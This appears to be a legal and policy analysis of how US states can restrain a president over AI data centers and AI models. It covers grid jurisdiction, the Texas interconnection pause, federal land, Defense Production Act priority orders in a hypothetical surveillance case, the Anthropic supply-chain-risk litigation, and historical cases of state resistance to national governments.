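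A data center buys its power at retail, but the power usually arrives over lines that FERC regulates. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC left the states authority over the terms of retail sales to very large customers, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the projects themselves. It claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service, including the studies that determine whether the grid needs new equipment to serve a data center. States can therefore block a site even if the regional grid could easily supply it, but they can't exempt a data center they want from the federal study process.

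Texas has more control over electricity for data centers than other states do. Most of the state is on a separate grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) acknowledges that wholesale sales within that grid are not interstate commerce. Texas officials decide how a data center connects to the grid and what it pays.

### The Texas law and the Texas pause

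Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed SB 6, which covers new customers that want at least 75 megawatts, in June 2025. These customers must prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. Developers had been requesting power in several places at once, which made demand look larger than it was.

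By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections to the Texas grid, and its operator, ERCOT, was reviewing requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The chairman of the state's utility commission had already said that much of the requested demand would never materialize.

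On 3 August Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center project in the queue before letting any move forward. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their owners, tax breaks, power sources and water use. It also identifies likely exemptions for projects in the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region and for sites that generate all their own power, which don't need ERCOT's approval.

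On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects. This made the second exemption less useful, because on-site gas turbines need air permits. In October, environmental groups noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits despite the order. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

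Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, although ERCOT still planned to finish its audit by 10 December. The agency's first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027.

The pause barely affected sites that were already under way. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, which serves OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, though Oracle hasn't confirmed the date.

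Abbott was worried about the grid and the water supply, and nothing suggests that he meant to limit Trump, a president of his own party. His order still shows how much a governor can do without a new law. According to National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*, the order specified what information to collect but not what a project had to show to pass. The danger is that a governor with that much discretion could approve the president's favored supplier first and leave its competitors waiting. There is no evidence that Abbott did so, but the public has little information with which to check. By 3 December, 95 percent of the projects had answered the survey, but only six had indicated that they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)).

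### Moratoria and special rates elsewhere

New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Some cities had acted earlier, including St. Charles, Missouri, which adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells.

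In Arizona that month, Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data center that would have needed city water. The refusal protected the city's water supply, but the developer moved ahead on the same land under county rules, switching to a cooling system that uses far less water. Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, rejected a data center in December 2025. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who was lobbying for the project, had warned the city that the federal government would soon take such decisions away from it.

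Utility commissions have mostly chosen to charge data centers more or require longer commitments from them. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved terms requiring new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of proposed projects then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, approved similar minimum payments for customers of 25 megawatts or more, under 14-year contracts.

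These rates protect other customers from paying for equipment that a data center never uses, but they do little to constrain a president. The projects that disappeared in Ohio were presumably speculative, and a laboratory with a federal contract and tens of billions of dollars to spend can sign a 14-year commitment.

### The attempt to move connections under federal control

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large customers to the transmission system. The statute he used lets the secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to the commission. His department claimed that connecting these customers "falls squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. If FERC had accepted that claim, it could have set federal terms for connections that states and their utilities had traditionally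 controlled.

In June 2026, FERC took a narrower step, giving the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction 60 days to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe this as less than the administration wanted. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the approach protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

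FERC upheld the states' authority four months later. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects a power shortage from 2027. It proposed that big new users either arrange for extra power or lose their supply first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FOX 32 Chicago reports in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that state officials will decide which customers lose power first. FERC Commissioner David Rosner urged them to write clear rules.

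That decision gives states power over data centers, including those that serve federal agencies. Illinois could require utilities to cut off data centers before homes and hospitals. But such a rule would apply only during a shortage, and it would have to treat data centers alike, because cutting off only those with federal customers would probably violate intergovernmental immunity.

By December all six operators had proposed new rules, which vary by region and set no national standard, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Under PJM's version, a data center could connect sooner if it agreed to cut its power use within five minutes of being told to. Failing to do so once would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. Federal rules may therefore come to limit data centers as much as state rules do.

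The division of authority could still shift in the president's favor. McGuireWoods notes that FERC left Wright's proposal open and did not rule out national action. The president nominates FERC's commissioners and chooses its chair, and a later commission could accept the claim of federal authority that the current one avoided. States would then have to persuade a court that connecting a retail customer is part of the retail service that Congress left to them.

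### Emergency orders

The executive can act faster under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden rise in demand, the energy secretary can, without notice or a hearing, order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections. A company isn't liable if obeying the order forces it to break a state environmental law. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

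Trump's Energy Department has used this power to override decisions that states had accepted. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Wright ordered it to stay open. Michigan's regulators had approved the closure as part of the owner's long-term plan. Wright renewed the order repeatedly, and Michigan's attorney general challenged it in court, arguing that there was no emergency.

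The Department of Energy can also issue emergency orders in Texas, even though ERCOT's separation from other grids shields the state from much of FERC's ordinary regulation. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers.

A president could use Section 202(c) to keep an existing data center supplied during a shortage, even if state rules would cut it off first. The power would be much less useful for a new data center. An order for a temporary connection doesn't rezone land or build a substation, and a court might doubt that a customer who hasn't yet arrived faces an emergency. The administration could still argue that the growth of AI is itself a sudden rise in demand. That argument would make an emergency power permanent, which is close to what Michigan says has happened at Campbell.

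### Data centers on federal land

Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, along with their power plants and transmission lines. It directs agencies to simplify federal environmental reviews, speed up permits and offer suitable federal land. It doesn't cancel any state permit requirement or local zoning rule. For projects on private land, the federal steps it shortens were usually not the main obstacle.

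The offer of federal land could matter more. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Trump won all four states, so he may not need federal land to get around their governments. In October the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards Air Force Base in California. Edwards is a better test of whether federal land lets him bypass a state, because California might refuse a similar project just outside the base.

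Federal ownership of land doesn't by itself free a private tenant from state law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. Five justices thought a state could impose environmental conditions on the mining, though they assumed the state could not use a land use plan to forbid it. By the same reasoning, a county probably couldn't use zoning to keep a data center off Edwards Air Force Base, but the state could limit pollution from the data center's turbines.

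A state has less power where it has ceded jurisdiction to the federal government, as on many older military bases. In these federal enclaves, state laws from before the transfer generally continue to apply, but later ones apply only if Congress allows them. A base may contain both ceded and unceded land, so lawyers would have to check the history of the exact parcel. State air rules apply even in enclaves, and the main statute on leasing military land lets states tax the tenant's interest in it.

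State law can also govern a federal site's water and electricity. When the federal government sets land aside, it keeps the right to enough water for the land's original purpose. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the government must get water for other uses under state law. A company's data center on a desert air base would probably count as one of those other uses. Since 1987, Congress has generally barred federal agencies from buying electricity in ways that conflict with state utility law. That restriction doesn't cover private tenants, but a tenant outside a federal enclave is an ordinary retail customer under state rules.

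A company could avoid most state control over a data center by building its own power plant and using a closed cooling system. The state would then control little except the air permit, unless the plant needed a gas pipeline or a backup connection to the grid.

### Refusing a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a laboratory wants a one-gigawatt site for a model that the president also wants, and a hostile state tries to stop it.

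California has many ways to block a large data center. State law usually requires a study of the project's environmental effects before a city or county can approve it, and neighbors can sue over the study. The state's energy commission must also license most gas plants of 50 megawatts or more. But high electricity prices may deter developers before any official rules on a project. Each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a site that uses one gigawatt continuously about $88 million a year, and industrial customers in California pay more than twice the Texas rate. The AI laboratories have their offices in California, but many of their largest computing sites are in other states, so the power to refuse a site gives California little leverage when companies don't want to build there.

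If one state refuses a data center, a willing state might approve it within months. A planned data center is much easier to move than a company's headquarters, because few researchers need to live near the computers. One state's refusal therefore mainly changes where the data center is built. Refusals by many states at once would matter more, since only some places have land, spare power and fast network connections. Texas is one of them, so a long moratorium there under Hinojosa would slow the industry more than anything California could do about sites.

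Delay can be expensive. Most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for one gigawatt, for the planning study that Abbott's order interrupted, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero*. If the laboratory had already bought $25 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, each idle day would cost it almost $14 million. A pause as long as the eight-week freeze on Texas permits would cost about $770 million. But the laboratory would bear that cost, and it might respond by asking the president for help.

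### Shutting an existing site

A state has much less power over a data center that is already running. Its owner has spent billions of dollars relying on valid permits, and courts generally protect that investment against a later change in zoning. If the state closed the data center, it could also have to compensate the owner for taking private property. A utility normally can't disconnect a customer who pays its bills and follows the rules.

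The state could still enforce the conditions it has already set. If the site ran more turbines than its air permit allowed, a judge could order some of them shut off. In a drought, the state could restrict the site's water along with everyone else's. These measures would have to respond to a real violation or shortage. If a governor admitted that she wanted to stop a federal agency from using the computers, her admission would be the best argument the site's lawyers had against the measures.

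This difference matters because a president may need very little computing power to do a lot of harm. Earlier in 2026, federal officials tried to obtain records on about 17 million commercial drivers. Suppose an AI model used 10 watt-hours to examine each record, about as much as a household LED bulb uses in an hour. That is a high figure, since Google put a typical text request to its Gemini model at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. Examining all the records would take 170 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in about ten minutes. Existing data centers could easily handle that, so a state could not prevent it by blocking every new one.

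New sites matter much more for training future models and for running AI on a scale that could replace large numbers of officials. A delay of two or three years would hinder a president who wanted those things, perhaps for the rest of his term. But a shortage of sites could also increase his power over AI companies. If states stopped approving data centers, federal land would become one of the few places to build, and his administration would choose the tenants. A company that needed a lease at Edwards Air Force Base would be more reluctant to refuse the president's other requests.

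A state that wants to restrain a president might get more from attaching conditions to data center approvals than from refusing them. The Texas audit made developers disclose their owners, and a state could require a similar disclosure whenever control of a large site changed. Conditions on how the federal government uses the models would be harder to defend, because zoning boards and utility commissions have authority over land and electricity, not over how the computers are used.

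### The case against local vetoes

The benefits of a data center spread across the country, while the noise, turbines and water use affect only the county where it is built. Each county may therefore have good reason to refuse a data center, even if the country as a whole would be better off with it. The minority-rule and national-security objections to state power are stronger here, because a single county could block a site that the armed forces need.

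Refusals can also lead companies to build in worse ways or places. Companies that can't get grid connections may install their own gas turbines, which can pollute more than the grid would. Others may build abroad. OpenAI and its partners are developing a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, where American states and courts would have little control over the computers. Opponents of presidential power should dislike that outcome too, because foreign sites depend heavily on export licenses and diplomacy, which the president directs.

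Local residents can fairly answer that they bear costs that national estimates overlook. In Abilene, sales tax revenue through May was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, but Kern reports that rents are up by nearly half. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs there, while the Texas Tribune has reported that running the campus takes about 100 people. Because these forecasts conflict, residents have reason to ask for guarantees before they agree. A veto lets them bargain for lower water use or a better share of the revenue.

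Since 1947, federal law has let a company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline take the land it needs, with compensation, even if the state objects. In 2021 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this power extends to state-owned land. Congress could create a similar certificate for data centers, and the national security argument would support one for sites the armed forces need. But this would move the choice of who may build from thousands of local governments to a few federal officials. Unless Congress set clear standards and let rejected companies go to court, the president who appointed those officials could use the certificates to reward laboratories that cooperated with him.

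## A test case in which the president orders a laboratory to supply its model

Suppose a president orders a San Francisco laboratory to give federal agencies priority use of its strongest model for domestic enforcement. The agencies want the model to search government and commercial records and suggest whom to question or arrest. The laboratory already sells the model to thousands of businesses, on terms that forbid mass surveillance. It dislikes the order but will obey if the law requires it. California objects, but the searches would run in existing data centers, so the state can't stop them by refusing land or electricity.

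### The power to put the government first

The president would probably rely on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Under section 101, he can make a company accept a contract it is capable of performing, and perform it ahead of its other work, if he "deems" the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The government still pays the company for the work. An executive who willfully refuses can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

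The president must make extra findings, including that a material is scarce, before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of every priority order, but the text of the Defense Production Act requires them only for control of the civilian market. The president would probably need them to cut off the laboratory's other customers, but probably not to put federal agencies first.

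Section 707 protects companies from liability for "damages or penalties" that result directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court let an aircraft maker use this defense against an airline whose jets had arrived late because of military work, even though officials had often asked informally for that work to take priority.

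Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date. A draft of the stopgap law that followed, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the law on 2 September, apparently with that date. In early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If the act lapsed, the president could not issue new priority orders under it, but section 707 doesn't expire.

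A House bill would allow priority orders only during a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. The limit would be modest, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Whether the act covers a model used for policing

The act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Homeland security "includes" efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and recover from them. A search for terrorists fits that description easily, but a search for people who have overstayed their visas doesn't. Federal lawyers would point out that the word "includes" leaves room for other efforts.

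Presidents have already defined national defense very broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for using an ever-expanding definition to subsidize favored industries. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million under the act for a gas pipeline to New York that state officials had opposed, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Such subsidies reveal little about how courts would treat a compulsory order, because the companies wanted the money and had no reason to challenge it, while a laboratory forced to sell its model would.

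The laboratory could also argue that the Defense Production Act is about the order in which companies serve their customers. Section 101 lets the president compel a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority." That made sense for steel, when an order to build tanks might have to wait behind orders to build cars. If the laboratory can serve a new customer in seconds, the government may not have to wait behind anyone. The government could answer that computing capacity is often short, and that a company can't give priority to a contract it has refused.

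Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The laboratory could therefore offer agencies its usual model on its usual terms, including the ban on mass surveillance. It could argue that it doesn't sell a version without safeguards, and that making its engineers write one would violate the First Amendment. These arguments are good but untested, and the department could rewrite its rules.

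In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said the Defense Department had threatened to use the act to force the company to remove safeguards, but the department then used a different measure against it.

### What the Anthropic dispute means for a state

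Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. The department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it on department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

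Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside because the statute behind it required a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority thought Anthropic's built-in restrictions qualified even if its motives were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought the law did not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the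 government opposed the request on 18 November.

Anthropic brought both cases itself, and neither ruling depended on anything a state had done. But the appeals court's reading could discourage companies from following state safety laws. If California required laboratories to build limits on surveillance into their models, the Defense Department could treat those limits as manipulation and exclude the companies that obeyed.

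Exclusion doesn't give a president the model, though the threat of it might persuade a laboratory to cooperate. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, even though it accepted that Anthropic was losing federal contracts and business customers. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) reports that the record showed billions of dollars in projected lost revenue. The court ruled on the merits nearly seven months after the designation, which was longer than the department had allowed for removing Claude.

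### Four measures aimed at the laboratory

California could pass **a law forbidding supply**. A law that named federal agencies would fail because it would discriminate against the federal government. A ban on selling AI to anyone for mass surveillance would avoid that problem, but a valid priority order would preempt it because the laboratory couldn't obey both. Section 707 would also protect the laboratory from state fines, so the law would give it little reason to refuse the order. The state would probably lose within a few weeks. The law might also come too late, since a new California statute normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to make it urgent. The state's chances would depend on a court finding that the act doesn't authorize the order. Even then, the law could fail if it left federal agents with no way to do their work, as in the immigration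 detention cases.

The attorney general could instead seek **a nuisance injunction against deployment**, using the same body of law as his suit against OpenAI. Section 707 mentions damages and penalties, not injunctions, so it might not protect the laboratory from a judge's order to suspend the model. But preemption would defeat an injunction that conflicted with a valid federal order. The laboratory could also try to move the case to federal court. Tyson Foods tried this and failed when workers' families sued over Covid-19 in its meat plants, because it couldn't show that it had acted under federal direction. A specific priority order would give the laboratory a much better argument.

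A new nuisance suit would gain the state little time, because the model would stay in use during the litigation. An injunction already in force might hold for one to three months before a federal judge exempted the federal agencies, if it covered every customer and rested on a real containment failure. The state would struggle to get such an injunction over surveillance alone, because the model would be working as intended and the harm would come from what federal agents did with its answers.

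**A disclosure or whistleblower duty** wouldn't delay the order. SB 53 would probably not apply to this kind of surveillance, so an engineer who reported an illegal search to a state agency would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. How much she could reveal would depend on preemption and federal secrecy law. If the information was unclassified, the California law would probably protect her from retaliation, and her report could give the state the evidence it needed to sue.

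If the laboratory has a nonprofit parent, as OpenAI does, the attorney general might have obtained conditions on the parent when the company reorganized. Those conditions might let a safety committee halt a model's release. If the model were already on sale, a valid priority order would override the conditions, and the state would gain no time. The state would have a better chance with an unreleased model, because the laboratory could say it doesn't yet supply it. If the committee kept blocking release, the dispute might take weeks or months to resolve. Preemption would again decide the outcome, but the laboratory's chances would depend on how a court applied the Commerce Department's rules to a model that only the laboratory's own staff had used.

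### Two measures aimed at the government

A suit against the federal government would directly raise the central question of whether the Defense Production Act authorizes the order. California would first need standing. If its unemployment office used the same model and processed claims more slowly because federal work came first, the state itself would be injured, but the federal government could remove that injury by buying more computing capacity.

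On the merits, California would argue that routine policing isn't national defense. Judges would focus on what Congress had approved. The word "deems" favors the president, but *Trump v. Illinois* showed that courts will sometimes read a security statute narrowly. California would have a reasonable chance of defeating an order for general policing, but a poor chance if the order were limited to terrorism.

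The first ruling might come within a month. California won its first order over the Guard in five days, and Lin issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Such an injunction could gain California many months if higher courts left it in place, but perhaps only days if they suspended it. The laboratory could bring the same claim, and its standing would not be in doubt, so the state would be wise to support that suit.

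California could also refuse to provide police or data. The anti-commandeering rule protects its decision not to lend officers, even if the laboratory has received a priority order. The Commerce Department's rules include state agencies in the definition of a "person" who can receive such an order, so a president might send one to the motor vehicle department for its photographs. That would raise the question, left open in *Printz*, of whether the anti-commandeering rule also bars federal demands for information.

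The state could withhold the records for as long as it chose, unless Congress validly required them. The federal government would still have the model, but the model's results would be less complete. The size of the gap would depend on what agencies could buy from data brokers or get from other states. The time estimates in the table assume that the laboratory would rather not comply and that the president cites the Defense Production Act.

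| State response | What decides it | Likely result | Time gained | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law forbidding supply | Preemption and intergovernmental immunity | State loses | A few weeks at most | Whether the act authorizes the order |
| Nuisance injunction | Preemption | Federal use continues | Little, or 1–3 months if already in force | Whether the model itself is dangerous |
| Disclosure or whistleblower duty | Preemption and federal secrecy law | Partly survives | None directly | How much is classified |
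| Conditions on a nonprofit parent | Preemption | Fails for a model already on sale | None, or weeks to months before release | Whether an unreleased model counts as something the company supplies |
| Suit against the federal government | Standing, then the meaning of the act | Uncertain, better against general policing | Days if suspended, months if not | Whether policing is national defense |
| Refusal of police and data | Anti-commandeering | State keeps its officers and some records | As long as it refuses | What agencies can get elsewhere |

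### If the laboratory agrees

If the laboratory wants the contract, the president doesn't need to compel it. An agency can buy the model under ordinary procurement law if Congress has provided the money. *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) would then give California little help, because in that case the government seized steel mills against their owners' will, and a willing seller has lost nothing. California would also lose the laboratory as its most useful ally in court. But the contract couldn't authorize searches that a privacy statute forbids, so California could still challenge those if it had standing.

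If it consented to supply its model, state regulation of the laboratory would be a little easier to defend, though a state ban on sales to the federal government would still fail. Without a priority order, section 707 wouldn't apply, and the laboratory would have only a contractor's limited protection from state law. The laboratory could ask the president for a priority order, which would give it a defense against state penalties that an ordinary contract might not provide.

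Conditions on the nonprofit parent would also become more useful, because a safety committee could object on safety grounds even if managers did not. Whistleblowers would matter more too, since a laboratory that welcomed the work would be less likely to reveal it. It would be just as hard as before to prove in a nuisance suit that the model was dangerous, and a state's refusal to supply police and data would work the same way.

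### If the president cites no statute

Suppose instead that the Defense Production Act has lapsed and the president orders the laboratory to supply the model anyway. Truman tried something similar with steel. On 8 April 1952, hours before a national strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills so that steel would keep reaching troops in Korea. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A trial judge blocked the seizure three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

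Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had shown neither. Being commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep factories running at home. Justice Jackson, whose three-part test *Medellin* later applied, emphasized that Congress had already passed laws on seizing property and that Truman had not followed them. One was the original Defense Production Act, which let presidents requisition property through a procedure the government had called "much too cumbersome." Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a president could act in an emergency to preserve military supplies until Congress decided what to do.

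Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. If a president took a model without a statute, that history would help California and the laboratory argue that the order falls in Jackson's weakest category. Federal lawyers could reply that Congress doesn't forbid something merely by letting a law expire. Their argument would be stronger if the country urgently needed the model to stop a foreign cyberattack than if agencies wanted it for routine arrests.

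If no statute authorized the order, it would not preempt California's laws. A general safety injunction and the conditions on the laboratory's nonprofit parent could both bind the laboratory. Section 707 would no longer protect the laboratory from penalties for complying, because it covers only orders issued under the act. The laboratory would then have a new reason to refuse the president. SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity also might not apply.

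A state ban on selling to federal agencies would still be discriminatory, even if the president had no power to demand the model. California's suit would be much stronger on the merits but would still require standing, so the laboratory would remain the better plaintiff. The state would have the same right to withhold its police. The president could also still threaten to exclude the laboratory from federal contracts, because procurement statutes give him that power and *Youngstown* doesn't take it away.

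## When states have and have not restrained national governments

No state has yet had to fight a presidential order to supply an AI model. But state and regional governments have opposed national ones for more than two centuries, over speech, slavery, schools and public health. Their record is a test of Madison's broader claim that dividing power between two levels of government protects people from both. The table also covers one region that defended oppression and several that helped the national government commit it, because including only conflicts in which the region was right would bias the test.

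| Case | What the regional governments wanted | What they controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Kentucky, 1798–1801 | An end to trials for criticizing the government | Their own legislatures | The law ran its full term |
| Northern states, 1842–1861 | Not to return people to slavery | Jails, officers, state courts | Returns became harder but continued |
| Arkansas, 1957–1959 | Segregated schools | The Guard and the schools | The president took the Guard; integration came slowly |
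| Western states, 1942 | Removal or confinement of Japanese Americans | Land records, local officials | Most supported the federal policy |
| Prussia, 1932 | To stay in office | Germany's largest police force | They lost power in a day |
| Russian regions, 2000–2004 | To keep their autonomy | Revenue, seats in parliament | They lost most of it |
| Brazilian states, 2019–2023 | Mostly, to control the pandemic | Police, hospitals, budgets | They largely held out |

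### Riker's doubts

In 1964 the political scientist William Riker made a well-known argument that federalism is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. As Magazinnik sets it out in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Britain was free under a centralized government, and Brazil was a federation under the dictatorship of Getúlio Vargas. The Brazilian example is weaker because the states had little left to decide after 1937, when Vargas put his own appointees in charge of them and had their flags burned in public.

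Riker also argued that federalism protects a minority's freedom to make policy wherever it is the local majority, which goes beyond the chance free speech gives it to win others over. In the United States, the minority that gained most from this was white southerners. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, quote his conclusion that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism."

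He offered a formula for deciding when a minority should have that right, which Magazinnik gives as U + D + E ≤ 0. U is the benefit of having one rule everywhere. D and E, both negative, are the burdens of deciding centrally and of enforcing the decision on people who object. The burden of enforcement is greatest where a minority is most attached to its way of life, as in the slaveholding South, so under the formula the slaveholders' determination would be a reason to leave them alone. The simpler alternative in Magazinnik's summary is to judge federalism by which minority benefits and what results.

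### The Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions

In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, and federal prosecutors used the law against opposition editors. Virginia and Kentucky, which the opposition controlled, protested. James Madison drafted Virginia's protest, and Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, secretly drafted Kentucky's. Kentucky declared the law void, and Virginia claimed that states had a duty to "interpose" against it. No other state joined them, and several northern legislatures replied that federal courts should decide whether a federal law was valid.

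The Virginia and Kentucky resolutions against the Sedition Act did not protect anyone from arrest, because the federal government could enforce the act with its own marshals and judges, without help from either state. In 1800 a federal court in Richmond, Virginia, sentenced the writer James Callender to nine months in jail for attacking President John Adams in print. Virginia's governor, James Monroe, did not obstruct the trial. Relief came from the voters, who elected Jefferson president that year. The act expired in March 1801, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. The resolutions may have helped his party organize, but it's hard to separate their effect from that of public anger over taxes and the army.

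### Northern resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act

The federal government needed Northern states' jails and officers to help return people who had escaped slavery. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not obstruct these returns, but Justice Joseph Story wrote that they did not have to help. Several states then closed their jails to slave catchers and forbade their officers to take part. Story's opinion was a precursor of the anti-commandeering rule.

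Congress responded in 1850 by giving fugitive slave cases to federal commissioners, who earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for letting the person go. Marshals could order bystanders to help capture people. Justice Stevens later warned of this kind of federal expansion in his *Printz* dissent.

Wisconsin went beyond refusing to cooperate. In 1854 a crowd broke Joshua Glover out of a Milwaukee jail, and federal officers arrested Sherman Booth, an abolitionist editor, for aiding the escape. Wisconsin's supreme court freed Booth and declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a state court cannot release a federal prisoner. Wisconsin's legislature denounced the decision in language borrowed from Kentucky's resolutions, and the state's supreme court never put the ruling into effect.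 Federal officers arrested Booth again, and he was in custody when President James Buchanan pardoned him in 1861.

Massachusetts got further by making the Fugitive Slave Act expensive to enforce. When a commissioner ordered Anthony Burns returned from Boston to slavery in 1854, the federal government needed soldiers and marines to get him past the crowds to a ship, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. The state passed a stricter law the next year, and nobody else is known to have been sent back from Massachusetts. President Franklin Pierce had been willing to spend that much once, but slaveholders had reason to doubt that he would do it every time. They did not respect the northern states' autonomy either, and South Carolina's 1860 declaration of secession listed northern laws like Massachusetts's among its grievances.

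*Federalism and Freedom*, a law review article, finds the case for states as protectors of liberty plausible only where they offer rival norms and a refuge from oppressive laws. But moving to another state helps people escape only state laws, not federal ones. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 applied in every state, so Glover had to go to Canada.

### Authoritarian states inside a democracy

Mickey's *Paths Out of Dixie* argues that the southern states were pockets of authoritarian rule from the 1890s until the early 1970s, and that the democratic federation around them helped sustain them. Their governors controlled the same forces that protect a state's independence. During a textile strike in 1934, Georgia Governor Eugene Talmadge declared martial law and had the National Guard put hundreds of workers in an internment camp (Scalawag's *Paths Out of Dixie review* (2015)).

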